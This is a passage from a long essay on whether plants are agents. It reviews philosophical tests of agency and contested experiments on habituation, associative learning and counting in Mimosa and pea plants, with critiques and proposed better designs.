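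At first, going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30%. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and repeats the trial often enough for the mouse to notice. If the mouse starts going left, there is an arrow from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's way of choosing. The mouse should also switch if the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

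Two more interventions show what the mouse is adapting for. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, the mouse should stop responding to where the cheese is, because its choice could not help it get the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it should stop caring about the ice. This would show that the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions. One is that agents respond in the best way to every intervention, which real mice don't do.

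For a plant, one could build a pot that reverses the effects of growth. A root that grows towards moisture normally gets more water, but in this pot, whichever side it grows towards dries out and the other side gets the water. The tip can still sense moisture. The root would pass the test if it eventually learned to grow away from moisture, and fail, at least as an individual, if it kept growing towards moisture until it dried up.

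If plants lived in such pots for thousands of generations, seedlings that happened to grow away from moisture would get more water and leave more offspring, so this behaviour might spread through the population. Natural selection would then have adapted the behaviour to its new effects without any individual root having changed what it did.

The same difficulty arises with machines. If an electrician rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone isn't. They say the same about programs that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. The training process counts as an agent, but the trained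 program generally doesn't if its behaviour no longer changes with the effects of its actions. A trained model that adjusts to feedback during a task might still count as one.

Including the creation process is almost the reverse of the self-maintenance account's best reply, which is that a system's goals depend on how it works now and not on its origin. Including it makes sense for someone who wants to find out where a system's purposes came from, or what a company's training is likely to produce. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular seedling acts, because the answer would be the same for every trait that natural selection has shaped, including petal colour.

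The test on the individual clarifies the phrase "only responds in ways that evolution has fixed". A response is fixed if it would continue even when it stopped achieving anything. Priming is not enough to pass the test, because a primed plant has changed in response to danger, and not necessarily to what its defences achieved. The plant would pass if it switched to another defence because caterpillars ignored the first.

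Two problems remain. First, a system may fail the test because it cannot detect the change, as a person would if nobody told them that the world worked differently. We therefore learn little from a plant's failure unless the plant could sense the effects of its growth. Second, the rat's isolated spinal cord seems to pass, at least in a small way, since it would presumably have learned to lower the leg if raising it had led to a shock. Either the cord is a minimal agent or an agent has to do more than adapt to the effects of its actions.

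### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If someone left the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the procedure would identify the mouse's position as its goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise this point. They divide the 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues into four properties, and argue that no one can tell whether a system has any of them without first making a choice that the system doesn't settle. Together, these choices make up a *reference frame*.

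- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of their surroundings. An oak's underground fungi raise the same question.
- **Source of action.** Someone has to choose the causal variables before asking where an action began. With one plausible choice a system may come out as an agent, and with another it may not.
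- **Goal.** One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to rule these out.
- **Adaptivity.** A system that follows a fixed table of responses changes its output when its input changes. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether any change of output is enough or the table itself has to change.

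Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They offer philosophical arguments and say that a formal definition of a frame and a proof are still to come. They also suggest Dennett's criterion as a possible way to choose between frames, favouring those that give better predictions or explanations.

The examples show that one must choose a frame. Abel and colleagues also call the choice arbitrary, but some frames are plainly worse than others. Giving a rock the goal of convincing people that it is a rock predicts nothing that geology doesn't, and an experimenter who leaves the cheese out of the graph will be surprised when the mouse changes direction. The choice hardly matters if every frame that predicts reasonably well gives the same answer, as seems likely for rocks and people. It matters more for a seedling, where fairly sensible frames may give different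 answers.

### Measuring what happens inside

Some researchers hope to avoid these choices by examining how a system processes information. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that on Abel's account agency could no longer be an objective feature of a system. They also think that behaviour alone can mislead, since the best poker player may lose because of bad cards. They sort systems into three classes, where I is the input, R the response and ε random error:

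- **Class I:** R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t). The system scales its input by some factor α, which may vary over time but doesn't depend on the input. It has no memory.
- **Class II:** R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The system transforms its input by a fixed rule T, which can make use of an internal record of past inputs.
- **Class III:** R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)). The rule itself changes after each response, in a way that depends on that response.

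Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents. They illustrate what distinguishes this class with simulations of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. When they drove the simulated memristor with a regular wave, a plot of its output against its input kept tracing the same loop, which shows memory under a fixed rule. When they added a slow mechanism that adjusted its sensitivity, the loop gradually shifted, which they take as a sign of Class III. The second component plainly isn't an agent, but this is consistent with their proposal because they don't claim that every Class III system is one.

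The thermostat shows how hard the classes are to apply. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" as another word for on/off control. They also say that in Class I one can work out the input from the output, apart from noise, but one cannot work out a room's exact temperature from whether the heating is on. The thermostat in their simulation switches on and off at regular intervals regardless of its input, so it behaves more like a timer.

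A deeper problem is that the line between Classes II and III depends on what someone decides to count as the rule and what they count as its memory. In *E. coli*, the signals that drive the swimming response also reset the sensitivity of the receptors. If the sensitivity is part of the rule, the rule changes with the response and the bacterium belongs in Class III. But one can equally treat the methyl groups on the receptors as a memory and the chemistry that adds and removes them as a fixed rule, which puts the bacterium in Class II. The same redescription works for the adjustable memristor, whose equations never change. So the point that Abel and colleagues make about adaptivity also applies to the hierarchy.

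Baravalle (2024), in *How (not) to Talk to a Plant*, assesses plants using automata theory, the branch of computer science that ranks abstract machines by the patterns they can recognise. The simplest machine in the standard ranking is the finite automaton, which has a limited number of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each input, and some states that count as recognising the pattern. A rough automaton for the flytrap would need three states: open and untouched, open with one recent touch, and shut. From the second state, another touch moves it to shut, and thirty seconds without a touch return it to the first.

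A finite automaton can count only up to a fixed number. It can't check, for instance, whether a run of one signal is followed by an equally long run of another when the runs can be any length. That takes a more powerful machine. Baravalle tentatively assumes that no non-human organism gets beyond finite automata, and ranks organisms by finer distinctions within that group. From experiments on electrical stimulation, Baravalle concludes that the flytrap can process more complex signals than other fast-moving plants such as *Mimosa*, but still has very limited flexibility. Other species might do better at other tasks. The ranking at least distinguishes between plants, which the claim that "plants are cognitive" does not. It is a poor measure of agency, though, because a long combination lock needs more states than this simple flytrap and does nothing on its own behalf.

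Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, come closer to Dennett. They try to match each internal state of a system with a belief about the world, in the form of a set of probabilities. The match is consistent only if, whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief is the one Bayes's rule would produce from the old belief and the input. They call the system, together with this interpretation, an agent if its outputs are also the best ones given its beliefs and some goal. The beliefs may be wrong as long as they are consistent.

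One could apply Biehl and Virgo's test to *E. coli* by reading the methyl groups as a belief about how much food there was a few seconds ago. The bacterium would probably fail, because the test requires exact updating and perfectly rational choices, which Biehl and Virgo say are not especially realistic assumptions for living things. One advantage of their test over the agents-and-devices calculation is that a rival model of the behaviour can't change the result. However, it requires complete knowledge of how the internal states change, which nobody has for a root.

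### Is agency only a fact about the observer?

In the invented root example, the odds of agency fell from 58:1 to less than 2:1 when the botanist found a better device model, even though the root hadn't changed. This looks like a good reason to say that the view is about observers rather than roots.

Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and their calculation measures how much sense each description makes. They therefore can't reply that all estimates of probability depend on what the observer knows. A doctor may change a diagnosis after a new test, but the diagnosis concerns an illness the patient had all along. On their view, there is no such hidden fact about whether a system is an agent.

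A more promising view is that agency is relative but not subjective. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, so whether it is poisonous depends on who eats it, but not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, once someone has specified the models and their weights, there is a fact about which description better predicts the root's turns. Two observers with different models are answering different questions, and each can check the other's answer.

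The changed-effects test depends even less on the observer. Someone has to choose the variables, but any observer could see whether a root reverses its growth in the altered pot. Such experiments can also reveal what is going on inside a system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who changes treatments when an experimenter cures one of the patients' diseases. By tracking these changes across many interventions, the experimenter can work out how the diseases cause each other without observing them directly. In simulations, this worked well even for agents that often made mistakes. A system that adapts in enough different situations must therefore carry information about causes, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so.

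Adlam and colleagues consider the objection that a system could rely on a table of the right action for every situation. They answer that in a complex environment the table would be impossibly large. Their answer is convincing for a person planning a journey, who has to allow for weather, delays and changes of mind. A seedling has far fewer options, and evolution might well have supplied it with a table that covers nearly all of them. Adapting in a handful of natural situations is therefore weak evidence that a plant has an internal model. Experiments under conditions its ancestors could not have encountered, such as the altered pot, would be much more informative.

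A harder objection is that a mechanical explanation need not rule out agency. A physiologist's account of a voter's raised arm doesn't show that nobody raised it, so it is hard to see why a better mechanical explanation of a root's growth should make that growth something that merely happens to the root. A defender can reply that a full account of the voter's brain and muscles would be enormously long, so "she wanted to vote" would remain the better explanation. That reply preserves the voter's agency but not the root's. If two roots behaved identically but one had a much shorter mechanism, the view could count only the root with the longer mechanism as an agent.

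## Whether plants learn from experience

If a plant could learn, its behavior would go beyond any fixed set of responses that evolution could have supplied, because what it learned would depend on its own experience. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, points out that learning is useful where the environment has regularities that instinct doesn't already exploit.

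One clear case of learning in plants would damage Adams's view the most, since it would refute the claim that plants are hardwired. Sceptical physiologists could accept that plants learn and ask which cells and proteins were responsible. The self-maintenance account doesn't require learning for agency. Learning also can't be enough for agency by itself, since many spam filters learn from examples.

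The changed-effects test requires a demanding kind of learning, in which a system adjusts to the effects of its own behaviour. The plant experiments tested simpler kinds. In the pea experiment, for instance, the light came on whichever way the plant was growing, so even a complete success would have shown that peas can learn what follows wind, but not that they can learn from the effects of their own growth.

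### Memory without learning

Rosciglione discusses a sense of memory that covers any capacity to retain information about earlier experiences. Priming and vernalisation (the effect of a long cold spell on flowering) are established examples of memory in this sense. The sense is very broad, since even a blown fuse retains a trace of the past.

In vernalisation, the plant inherits the link between cold and flowering. Winter affects when it flowers, but experience doesn't change what cold leads to. By contrast, a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome could, with different experience, have learned to salivate at a bell instead, or at neither. Priming is a little closer to learning, but the chemicals that prime a plant signal danger to its whole species from the start.

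*Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?* (Vishton and Bartosh, 2025) describes a case that is easier to mistake for learning. When researchers touched the roots of thale cress, calcium rushed into the root cells, and more entered if the plant had received blue light within a certain period before the touch. The response depended on two events at different times, but the plant didn't need any experience of light and touch occurring together, and light never became a sign of touch.

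Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower in environments where it matters*, distinguish priming and vernalisation from habituation. In priming and vernalisation, an experience leaves a mark on the plant's genetic material that affects its behaviour only later. In habituation, the plant responds, and each response makes the next one smaller.

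Habituation is a borderline case of learning. A plant could inherit the general rule "respond less to whatever keeps happening without doing harm", and its own experience would then determine only which stimulus it ignored. Even so, experience contributes more to habituation than to vernalisation.

### How to tell habituation from a tired plant

Motor fatigue and sensory adaptation both look like habituation. In motor fatigue, the organism can no longer make the movement, and in sensory adaptation, it no longer detects the stimulus properly. Someone who has stopped noticing a ticking clock has habituated, because they can still hear it clearly if asked to listen.

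Psychologists have used a list of nine characteristics of habituation since 1966, and revised it several times. For plants, these controls matter most:

- **A different stimulus.** If the plant still responds fully to something new, it can still make the movement. The new stimulus mustn't be stronger, because a tired plant might still respond to a harder jolt.
- **Dishabituation.** After the new stimulus, the experimenter returns to the old one. If the response to the *old* stimulus has revived, the plant had not lost its ability to detect it.
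- **Rest.** Tiredness should wear off once the plant has had time to recover, so a decline that outlasts recovery needs another explanation.
- **Untrained plants.** Plants of the same age, in the same conditions, show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

Testing for *dishabituation* requires a comparison with rest alone, because a response may recover with time. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* makes this comparison in fruit flies, which jump at certain smells but soon stop if the smell is repeated. The researchers shook some flies hard for 75 seconds and left others alone. When the smells had come at least a minute apart, the shaken flies jumped more at the next one than the rested flies did. Shaking made no difference when the smells had come faster than that, which suggests that those flies were just tired.

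An experiment that passes one control for learning may still fail others. In *Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis*, researchers grew roots in an electric field, which makes them bend towards the negative electrode. The response weakened after about three hours. When the researchers reversed the field after 17 hours, the roots immediately turned the other way, so they had not lost the ability to bend. But a sensor that adapts to steady conditions would also respond to a sudden reversal. The receptors of *E. coli* adapt in this way, and few people would call that learning.

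### Dropping a plant 420 times

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within a second or two of a touch. This probably deters animals from eating it, but photosynthesis falls by up to 40% while the leaves are closed. A plant that folded at every harmless bump would waste a lot of light. The German botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer reported in 1873 that the plant became less sensitive when he stimulated it repeatedly.

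Gagliano and colleagues put each potted plant in a holder on a steel rail and let it slide 15 cm onto a foam base, which made all the leaves fold. They gave 16 plants one drop in the morning and another eight hours later, and found no significant change. They then trained 56 others with seven series of 60 drops in one day, with five or ten seconds between drops. Half the plants lived in dim light and half in light about two and a half times as bright.

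The leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and by the end of the training they no longer closed at all. The plants in dim light, which had the least light to spare, reopened sooner and more fully. After the sixth series, the researchers shook each plant for five seconds, and the leaves folded as they had after the first drop. After a final series of drops ten minutes later, the leaves were open again.

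The shaking test is good evidence against complete exhaustion. Gagliano and colleagues call it a dishabituation test, but it was a test with a different stimulus, because the response to drops did not revive afterwards. It is therefore weaker evidence against sensory adaptation. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017) argue in *Plants learn and remember*, a later defence of the study, that the plants must still have perceived the drops because they showed their habituated response again. But the habituated response was to keep the leaves open, and a plant that had stopped detecting drops would also have kept its leaves open.

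In a critique, Biegler argued that the evidence for habituation was insufficient, suspecting that the plants were suffering from motor fatigue and pointing out that the study had not tested several of the standard criteria. Gagliano and colleagues replied that an exhausted plant couldn't have folded its leaves when shaken, and that earlier researchers had already examined several of the missing criteria. They said Biegler had admitted that fatigue did not easily explain all the results, and complained that Biegler offered no new data.

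The 2014 study is best known for claiming that the plants remembered their training for a month. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, mainly because the researchers measured the leaves only at the end of each series of 60 drops. By then, a plant that had forgotten everything would have had at least five minutes to habituate again.

Six days after training, the plants in dim light kept their leaves as open as before, while the response of those in bright light had declined by 23%. The researchers accept that quick relearning could explain this result. They also noticed that some plants didn't close fully, and that others reopened after only two or three drops. This is better evidence of memory, but the researchers did not measure this behavior systematically.

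For the 28-day test, the researchers moved 26 plants from dim light to bright or the reverse and then left them alone. The plants moved from dim to bright light had leaves as open at the end of the test's first series as at the end of their original training. But their leaves were also as open as after the first series of that training (p = 0.51), when the plants had no earlier training to remember. This result would therefore be expected whether or not the plants had a month-long memory.

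The plants that went from bright to dim light kept their leaves more open than ever before, but dim light has this effect anyway. Simon, Hodson and Roitberg (2016), in *State dependence, personality, and plants*, found that *Mimosa* is less likely to close its leaflets after a disturbance when the light is low or the plant is short of energy. In reply to the worry about relearning, Gagliano and colleagues point out that the plants' responses varied less than in the first training, by 85% in one group and 63% in the other. This is suggestive, but the plants were also a month older, and the untrained plants in the comparison received only one drop, not a full series.

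### Later tests on Mimosa

Other researchers have since found more evidence that the decline depends on the stimulus. In *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021), wild plants in Monteverde, Costa Rica, habituated to very light touches but not to simulated leaf damage. They also habituated faster if they had received the same harmless touches 15 days earlier. Fatigue does not easily explain the difference between touch and damage, since closing its leaves should tire a plant whatever made them close. However, damage may also be a stronger stimulus than a light touch.

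*Habituation formation induced by repeated cold stimulation in Mimosa pudica* (Oh et al., 2026), a conference poster, describes how the plant's electrical signals change with repeated cold. Cold water on one spot at first produced an action potential and made the leaflets fold. Both responses shrank with repetition, and by about the tenth time neither was detectable. A touch then produced both again. In some cases the reduced response to cold lasted for more than a week, and experiments with drugs that block the flow of ions suggested that calcium was involved. The response to touch shows that the plant could still produce a signal and fold, but not whether it could still detect cold.

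*Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) describes an older experiment with the same limitation. Plants that had stopped responding to drops of water still folded when someone touched them with a finger. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier take this as evidence against fatigue, but a finger may press harder than a drop.

Some findings do point towards exhaustion. In *Mechanisms and Plasticity in Leaves and Leaflets in a Creeping Legume, Mimosa pudica*, also from Costa Rica, researchers repeatedly touched the joint at the base of the leaf stalk. The stalk fell furthest the first time and much less the second, and its response stayed low afterwards. The researchers attribute this to exhausted energy and ion channels that reset slowly. This doesn't refute the claim about leaflets, because the joint at the base of the stalk may tire faster than the small joints that fold the leaflets.

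*The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding in response to mechanical disturbance* (Buti, Checcucci and colleagues, 2025) casts more doubt on the original experiment, because its plants were also dropped in their pots and Stefano Mancuso co-authored both papers. Photosynthesis became less efficient in plants after one or more drops, possibly because they were running short of energy, and a lack of energy could also limit leaf movement. After repeated drops, genes involved in resisting stress became more active. So the drops may not have been as harmless as the definition of habituation requires.

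Repetition doesn't always weaken a plant's response. According to *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, Reed-Guy and colleagues found in 2017 that leaves sometimes stayed closed for longer as trials went on, which suggests sensitisation, the opposite of habituation. But Kirkman's bachelor's thesis, *A Study of Habituation Behavior and Pavlovian Conditioning in the 'Mimosa pudica' Plant* (2025), reported a steady decline in the response to puffs of air over 30 days. Kirkman automated the puffs and used software to measure the leaves without knowing which treatment each plant had received, but concluded that the experiment still needed more controls.

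*Mimosa* often responds less to a repeated stimulus while remaining able to respond to another. Researchers disagree about whether this is habituation in the full sense, though learning seems to explain the leaflets' behavior in the Monteverde experiment better than fatigue does. They also dispute the claim of a 28-day memory.

One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would first check that drops and shakes fold untrained leaves equally well, then train half the plants with each. They would film the response to every stimulus, and the scorers would not know how each plant had been trained. If the plants habituate, those trained with drops should stop folding when dropped but still fold when shaken, and those trained with shakes should do the reverse. Brief exposure to the other stimulus should then restore the original response more than rest alone does. To test memory, the researchers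 would compare the plants' response to the *first* drop 28 days later with the first-drop response of untrained plants of the same age in the same light.

### Wind as a sign of light

Associative learning would be a larger discovery, because the plant would have to connect two things that have no fixed relation. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at food without training, which makes food an *unconditioned stimulus*. The sound of a metronome did not make them salivate at first, but it became a *conditioned stimulus* because food repeatedly followed it.

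Researchers tried to condition plants in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with *Mimosa*. Calvo's laboratory at the University of Murcia describes the results as a mixture of negative, positive and confusing evidence. Markel says these experiments generally failed or lacked the controls to rule out other explanations.

In 2016, Gagliano and four colleagues adapted Pavlov's method to pea seedlings, using blue light instead of food and wind instead of the metronome. Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube, with a lamp and a fan on the arms. In preliminary tests, all 20 seedlings grew towards a lamp that stayed on one side. Another 30 seedlings, with lamps on both sides and a fan on one, showed no preference for either arm.

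Training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session the fan blew for 90 minutes. The lamp came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on until 30 minutes after the fan stopped. For one group, wind and light always came from the same arm, and for the other, they always came from opposite arms. The side with the light varied irregularly from session to session.

On the fourth day the lamps stayed off, and the seedlings grew tall enough to enter one arm or the other. All the seedlings without a fan that day grew into the arm where they had last received light. For the rest, the researchers placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the association would grow into the other arm, and about two thirds did. The difference from the seedlings without a fan was statistically significant in both groups (p = 0.0027 and p = 0.0017).

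The design was clever because it set the place where light had last been against the place where wind indicated it would be. But Markel points out that the fan may instead have merely interfered with growth towards the last light. In both groups, a seedling counted as having learned if it grew away from that light. If the fan had made growth random, about half the seedlings would have done so.

The two-thirds result could be due to chance, because each group in the first experiment had only 13 seedlings with a fan. If 13 seedlings chose at random, nine or more would enter a given arm about 13% of the time. The small p values came from comparing these seedlings with the seedlings without a fan, which had all grown towards where the light had last been. The case for learning therefore depends heavily on the unanimous result in the seedlings without a fan.

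### The attempt to repeat it

Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and stricter scoring. In the original study, the two people who ran the experiment also scored the plants. Markel shuffled the tubes, removed the lamps and fans, and left the room while someone with no other part in the experiment recorded which arm each plant had entered. A plant counted only if it had grown more than 5 mm into one arm and not at all into the other.

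| Training | Counted with fan | Counted without fan | p value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and light from the same arm | 61 | 60 | 0.335 |
| Wind and light from opposite arms | 42 | 40 | 0.387 |

Neither difference was significant. Unlike those in the original study, the plants without a fan had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. In a further group of 27 plants that had received moving light and no wind at all, the direction of growth did not differ significantly from chance. This makes learning harder to detect, because a fan can't redirect plants that don't reliably grow in a particular direction.

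The replication had two other weaknesses. Markel couldn't get the original variety of pea, Massey Gem, and used a close relative called Green Arrow. Markel thinks it unlikely that one variety can learn and the other can't, but accepts that Massey Gem may respond more strongly to light. Markel also had to exclude about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. That reduced the sample, but it would have hidden learning only if the excluded plants learned better than the rest.

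The original researchers, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that the replication could not have worked. They argue that an unconditioned stimulus must produce its response every time, as food did for Pavlov's dogs, and that light didn't do this for Markel's peas. In their own experiments, peas trained at other phases of the daily cycle grew towards light weakly or not at all, and showed no learning. They suspected that stray light had affected Markel's peas, because the tubes were close together in a small cabinet, whereas the original team's tubes stood about 20 cm apart in a dark room.

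In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Markel (2020) replied that the original result was the surprising one. Most experiments on phototropism use at least three hours of light from one side, and thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after one hour. The peas had received only an hour at a time, from changing sides, and the lamps shone on them mostly from above. Young shoots also sway in circles as they grow, which makes it less likely that an hour of light would determine which arm a plant entered many hours later. Markel also adjusted pictures of the two set-ups to make their brightness comparable and concluded that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference in stray light, but conceded that the closer spacing did let in more background light.

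If light didn't guide the plants, the objection is right that Markel's result is weak evidence that peas *can't* learn. But the objection doesn't restore the original evidence, which looked strong because the plants responded perfectly to light, a result Markel could not reproduce. Requiring a response every time also seems too strict. A stimulus that worked four times out of five would still allow a test, though the test would need more plants.

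No successful replication has appeared since. *A case study of learning in plants*, from Calvo's MINT Lab, which is sympathetic to plant cognition, describes attempts to repeat the experiment and lists 11 problems, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to the design and equipment. The list is useful for anyone who wants to try again, but it also suggests that the method is delicate. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as failed. Kirkman tried to teach *Mimosa* a link between air flow and vibration and found a difference between trained and control plants over 28 days, but describes the evidence as preliminary and unclear.

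The claim that plants learn by association is currently unsupported, though Markel has said that this does not mean it is false.

A better experiment would first find a dose of light that reliably guides Massey Gem peas without a fan. It would then put the fan in *either* arm for both kinds of training. If the peas have learned, those trained with wind and light together should grow towards the fan, and those trained with them apart should grow away from it. A fan that only disturbs growth could not have opposite effects on the two groups. A further group would receive the same amounts of wind and light at unrelated times. If two thirds of trained plants follow the signal, about 40 counted plants in each main group should usually be enough to detect it, which means planting nearly 70 per group if 40% drop out again. Ideally, Gagliano and Markel would agree on the method beforehand.

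### Do Mimosa plants count days?

The newest claim is about counting. Vishton and Bartosh grew *Mimosa* in a dark tent where the lamps came on for two days in a row and stayed off on the third. They wanted to know whether the plants would start moving differently before a dark day and, if so, whether the plants were counting the light periods or only tracking time.

The researchers planted five seeds in each of 18 cups and stood the cups so close together that the plants often touched. A camera took a picture every 20 seconds, and a computer measured how much the image had changed. This gave a single measure of movement for the whole group. The most informative hours were those just before the lamps were due to come on, when the plants had already been in darkness for several hours whichever kind of day was coming.

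| Phase | Length of one "day" | Cycles analysed | Movement before first light day | Before second light day | Before dark day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 23 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 20 hours | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Random, 10–32 hours | 30 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| 3, part | Only 12–24 hours | 23 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.24 |

At the start of the first phase, the plants moved more before dark days than before other days. After about five cycles, they began to move less before dark days. This change was statistically significant (p = 0.003) and followed the kind of curve psychologists often see when animals learn.

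The second phase used shorter days and was meant to test whether the plants were tracking number or elapsed time. Shorter days should have disrupted a 72-hour rhythm. The averages kept the same order, and Vishton and Bartosh conclude that the plants adapted immediately. But the difference between the days in these hours was not significant (p = 0.415), so six cycles were too few to establish that the plants had adapted.

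In the third phase, the day length changed at random after every cycle. Across all day lengths, the plants moved roughly as much before a dark day as before the first light day. The expected pattern appeared only when days lasted 12 to 24 hours, and reversed when they were shorter or longer. Vishton and Bartosh suggest that the plants can't register light periods of less than six hours or remember them for more than 72 hours. They acknowledge that they found these limits only after looking at the data. Even when days lasted 12 to 24 hours, the difference in movement between the dark day and the first light day was smaller than the standard error of either average.

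Timing remains a serious alternative to counting as an explanation. Plants have a daily clock, and a response that depended on it might well persist when days were moderately short but fail when they were very short or long. Counting would also fail if the plants had the limits that Vishton and Bartosh propose, so the range from 12 to 24 hours doesn't favour either explanation.

The total amount of light is another possible explanation. At the start of a dark day in the first phase, the plants had received 24 hours of light in the previous 48. At the start of either light day, they had received only 12. If plants move less after more light, they will move less before dark days without counting anything. Varying the length of the days doesn't remove this problem, because two light periods still provide twice as much light as one of the same length.

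Vishton and Bartosh address a similar worry, that fatigue or stimulation might have built up. They reply that they know of no such mechanism that would develop gradually over 15 days and then carry over to days of a different length. The gradual change is the best evidence for learning. But the plants also grew during those weeks and had to adjust to much less light than usual, and the study had no control group to show how such plants would have behaved on another schedule. The evidence that the pattern carried over comes from the two weaker phases.

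They acknowledge most of this. They don't claim to have conclusively demonstrated counting, they call for replication with additional controls, and they say that a few plants, or even one, might have produced the whole effect. They defend studying a single group by borrowing a remark that one talking pig would be enough to prove that pigs can talk. One case is enough when the observation is unmistakable, but here the evidence is a difference of about 6% in how much a picture of a crowded table changed, and the analysis treats successive cycles from the same plants as separate cases.

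The claim that *Mimosa* counts light periods is therefore unsupported, and the more modest claim that it learned the three-day pattern rests on one uncontrolled experiment. To test for learning, researchers could film plants in separate pots and give half of them the same number of light and dark days in random order. If plants learn the pattern, only those given the regular one should come to move less before dark days. To test for counting, researchers could occasionally replace the two light periods with a single one that provides as much light as both. A plant that counts should move as it does after one light period, while a plant that responds to the total amount of light should move as it does after two.

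## Whether plants choose between options

A system can choose without having learned anything. A newly hatched chick may be choosing when it pecks at one grain and ignores another, though it has hardly had time to learn. So even if peas can't learn, plants might still make decisions, in the sense of selecting between courses of action by evaluating them.

### How a flytrap counts touches

A signal that builds up and fades would produce the Venus flytrap's two-touch rule, which looks like counting to two. In 2020, Suda and colleagues gave flytraps a gene for a protein that glows in the presence of calcium. The calcium in the leaf cells rose after one touch and then began to fall. A second touch soon afterwards pushed it past the level at which the trap shut.

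Suppose, with invented numbers, that each touch adds one unit of calcium, that half of the calcium disappears every 20 seconds, and that the trap shuts at 1.35 units. Ten seconds after a touch, 0.71 units are left, so another touch brings the total to 1.71 and the trap shuts. After 30 seconds, 0.35 units are left, and another touch is just enough to shut it. After 40 seconds, only 0.25 units are left, so another touch brings the total to 1.25 and the trap stays open. The leaf doesn't have to store the number of touches to respond this way. One unusually large signal would also shut this trap, which wouldn't happen if it were counting touches.

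A fading signal may also help explain why sources give different figures for the time limit. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* gives 20 seconds, while others give about 30. Anything that made the signal larger or slowed its decay would lengthen the limit.

Digestion also depends on the number of touches, but it requires more of them. In 2016, Böhm and colleagues found that the genes for digestive enzymes became more active as the number of touches rose. A trapped insect may struggle for hours, so a slower signal than calcium, probably jasmonate, has to record the total over that time. The trap therefore uses more resources for digestion when its prey is livelier, and few when a dead leaf falls in.

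This behaviour is useful but a poor example of a decision. The trap compares one quantity with a fixed threshold, as a thermostat does, and nothing in it evaluates what it would gain by staying open. Any balancing of the harm of a false alarm against the benefit of a fly happened through natural selection, which set the threshold. A better candidate would need at least two options, with separate evidence about each.

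### Two hosts for a parasite

Dodder is a parasitic vine whose seedlings starve unless they find a host within days. In 2006, Runyon, Mescher and De Moraes reported that the seedlings grew towards tomato plants, and also towards chemicals extracted from tomatoes when no plant was there. When tomato and wheat were available, the seedlings preferred tomato. Lee and colleagues recount that if wheat was the only host nearby, the seedlings grew towards it, but more slowly and with fewer tendrils.

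Attraction and repulsion together could explain this apparent preference for the better host and willingness to settle for the worse one. Runyon and colleagues also found that one of the chemicals given off by wheat repels dodder. Suppose tomato attracts a seedling with a strength of 4, while wheat attracts it with a strength of 3 and repels it with a strength of 2, leaving a net attraction of 1. A seedling between the two would bend towards tomato, and one with only wheat nearby would bend slowly towards wheat.

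Even this explanation involves a comparison. The stem can't grow in both directions, so its path depends on the difference in how strongly the two hosts attract it. But the same is true of a seedling between a bright lamp and a dim one. If this is enough evidence to say that dodder decides between hosts, we should probably also say that the seedling decides between lamps.

Researchers could test whether dodder does more than grow toward the stronger smell by comparing seedlings with different levels of reserves. A seedling that has nearly used up its reserves would do better to attach to nearby wheat than to more distant tomato. If such seedlings grew toward the wheat even when the smell of tomato was stronger, and well-supplied seedlings didn't, the strength of the smell alone could not explain the difference.

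Some researchers describe the growth of maize roots as "binary decision making". Lee and colleagues report that roots reaching a fork grow into each arm equally often if neither contains an airborne chemical. They grow towards ether or ethylene and away from methyl jasmonate, and combinations of chemicals can change the result. The attraction to ether weakens the claim that the root is evaluating its options, because ether vapour stops thale cress seedlings from bending towards light and has no obvious benefit for a maize root. The chemicals may simply affect how the root grows.

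### Different responses to neighbours

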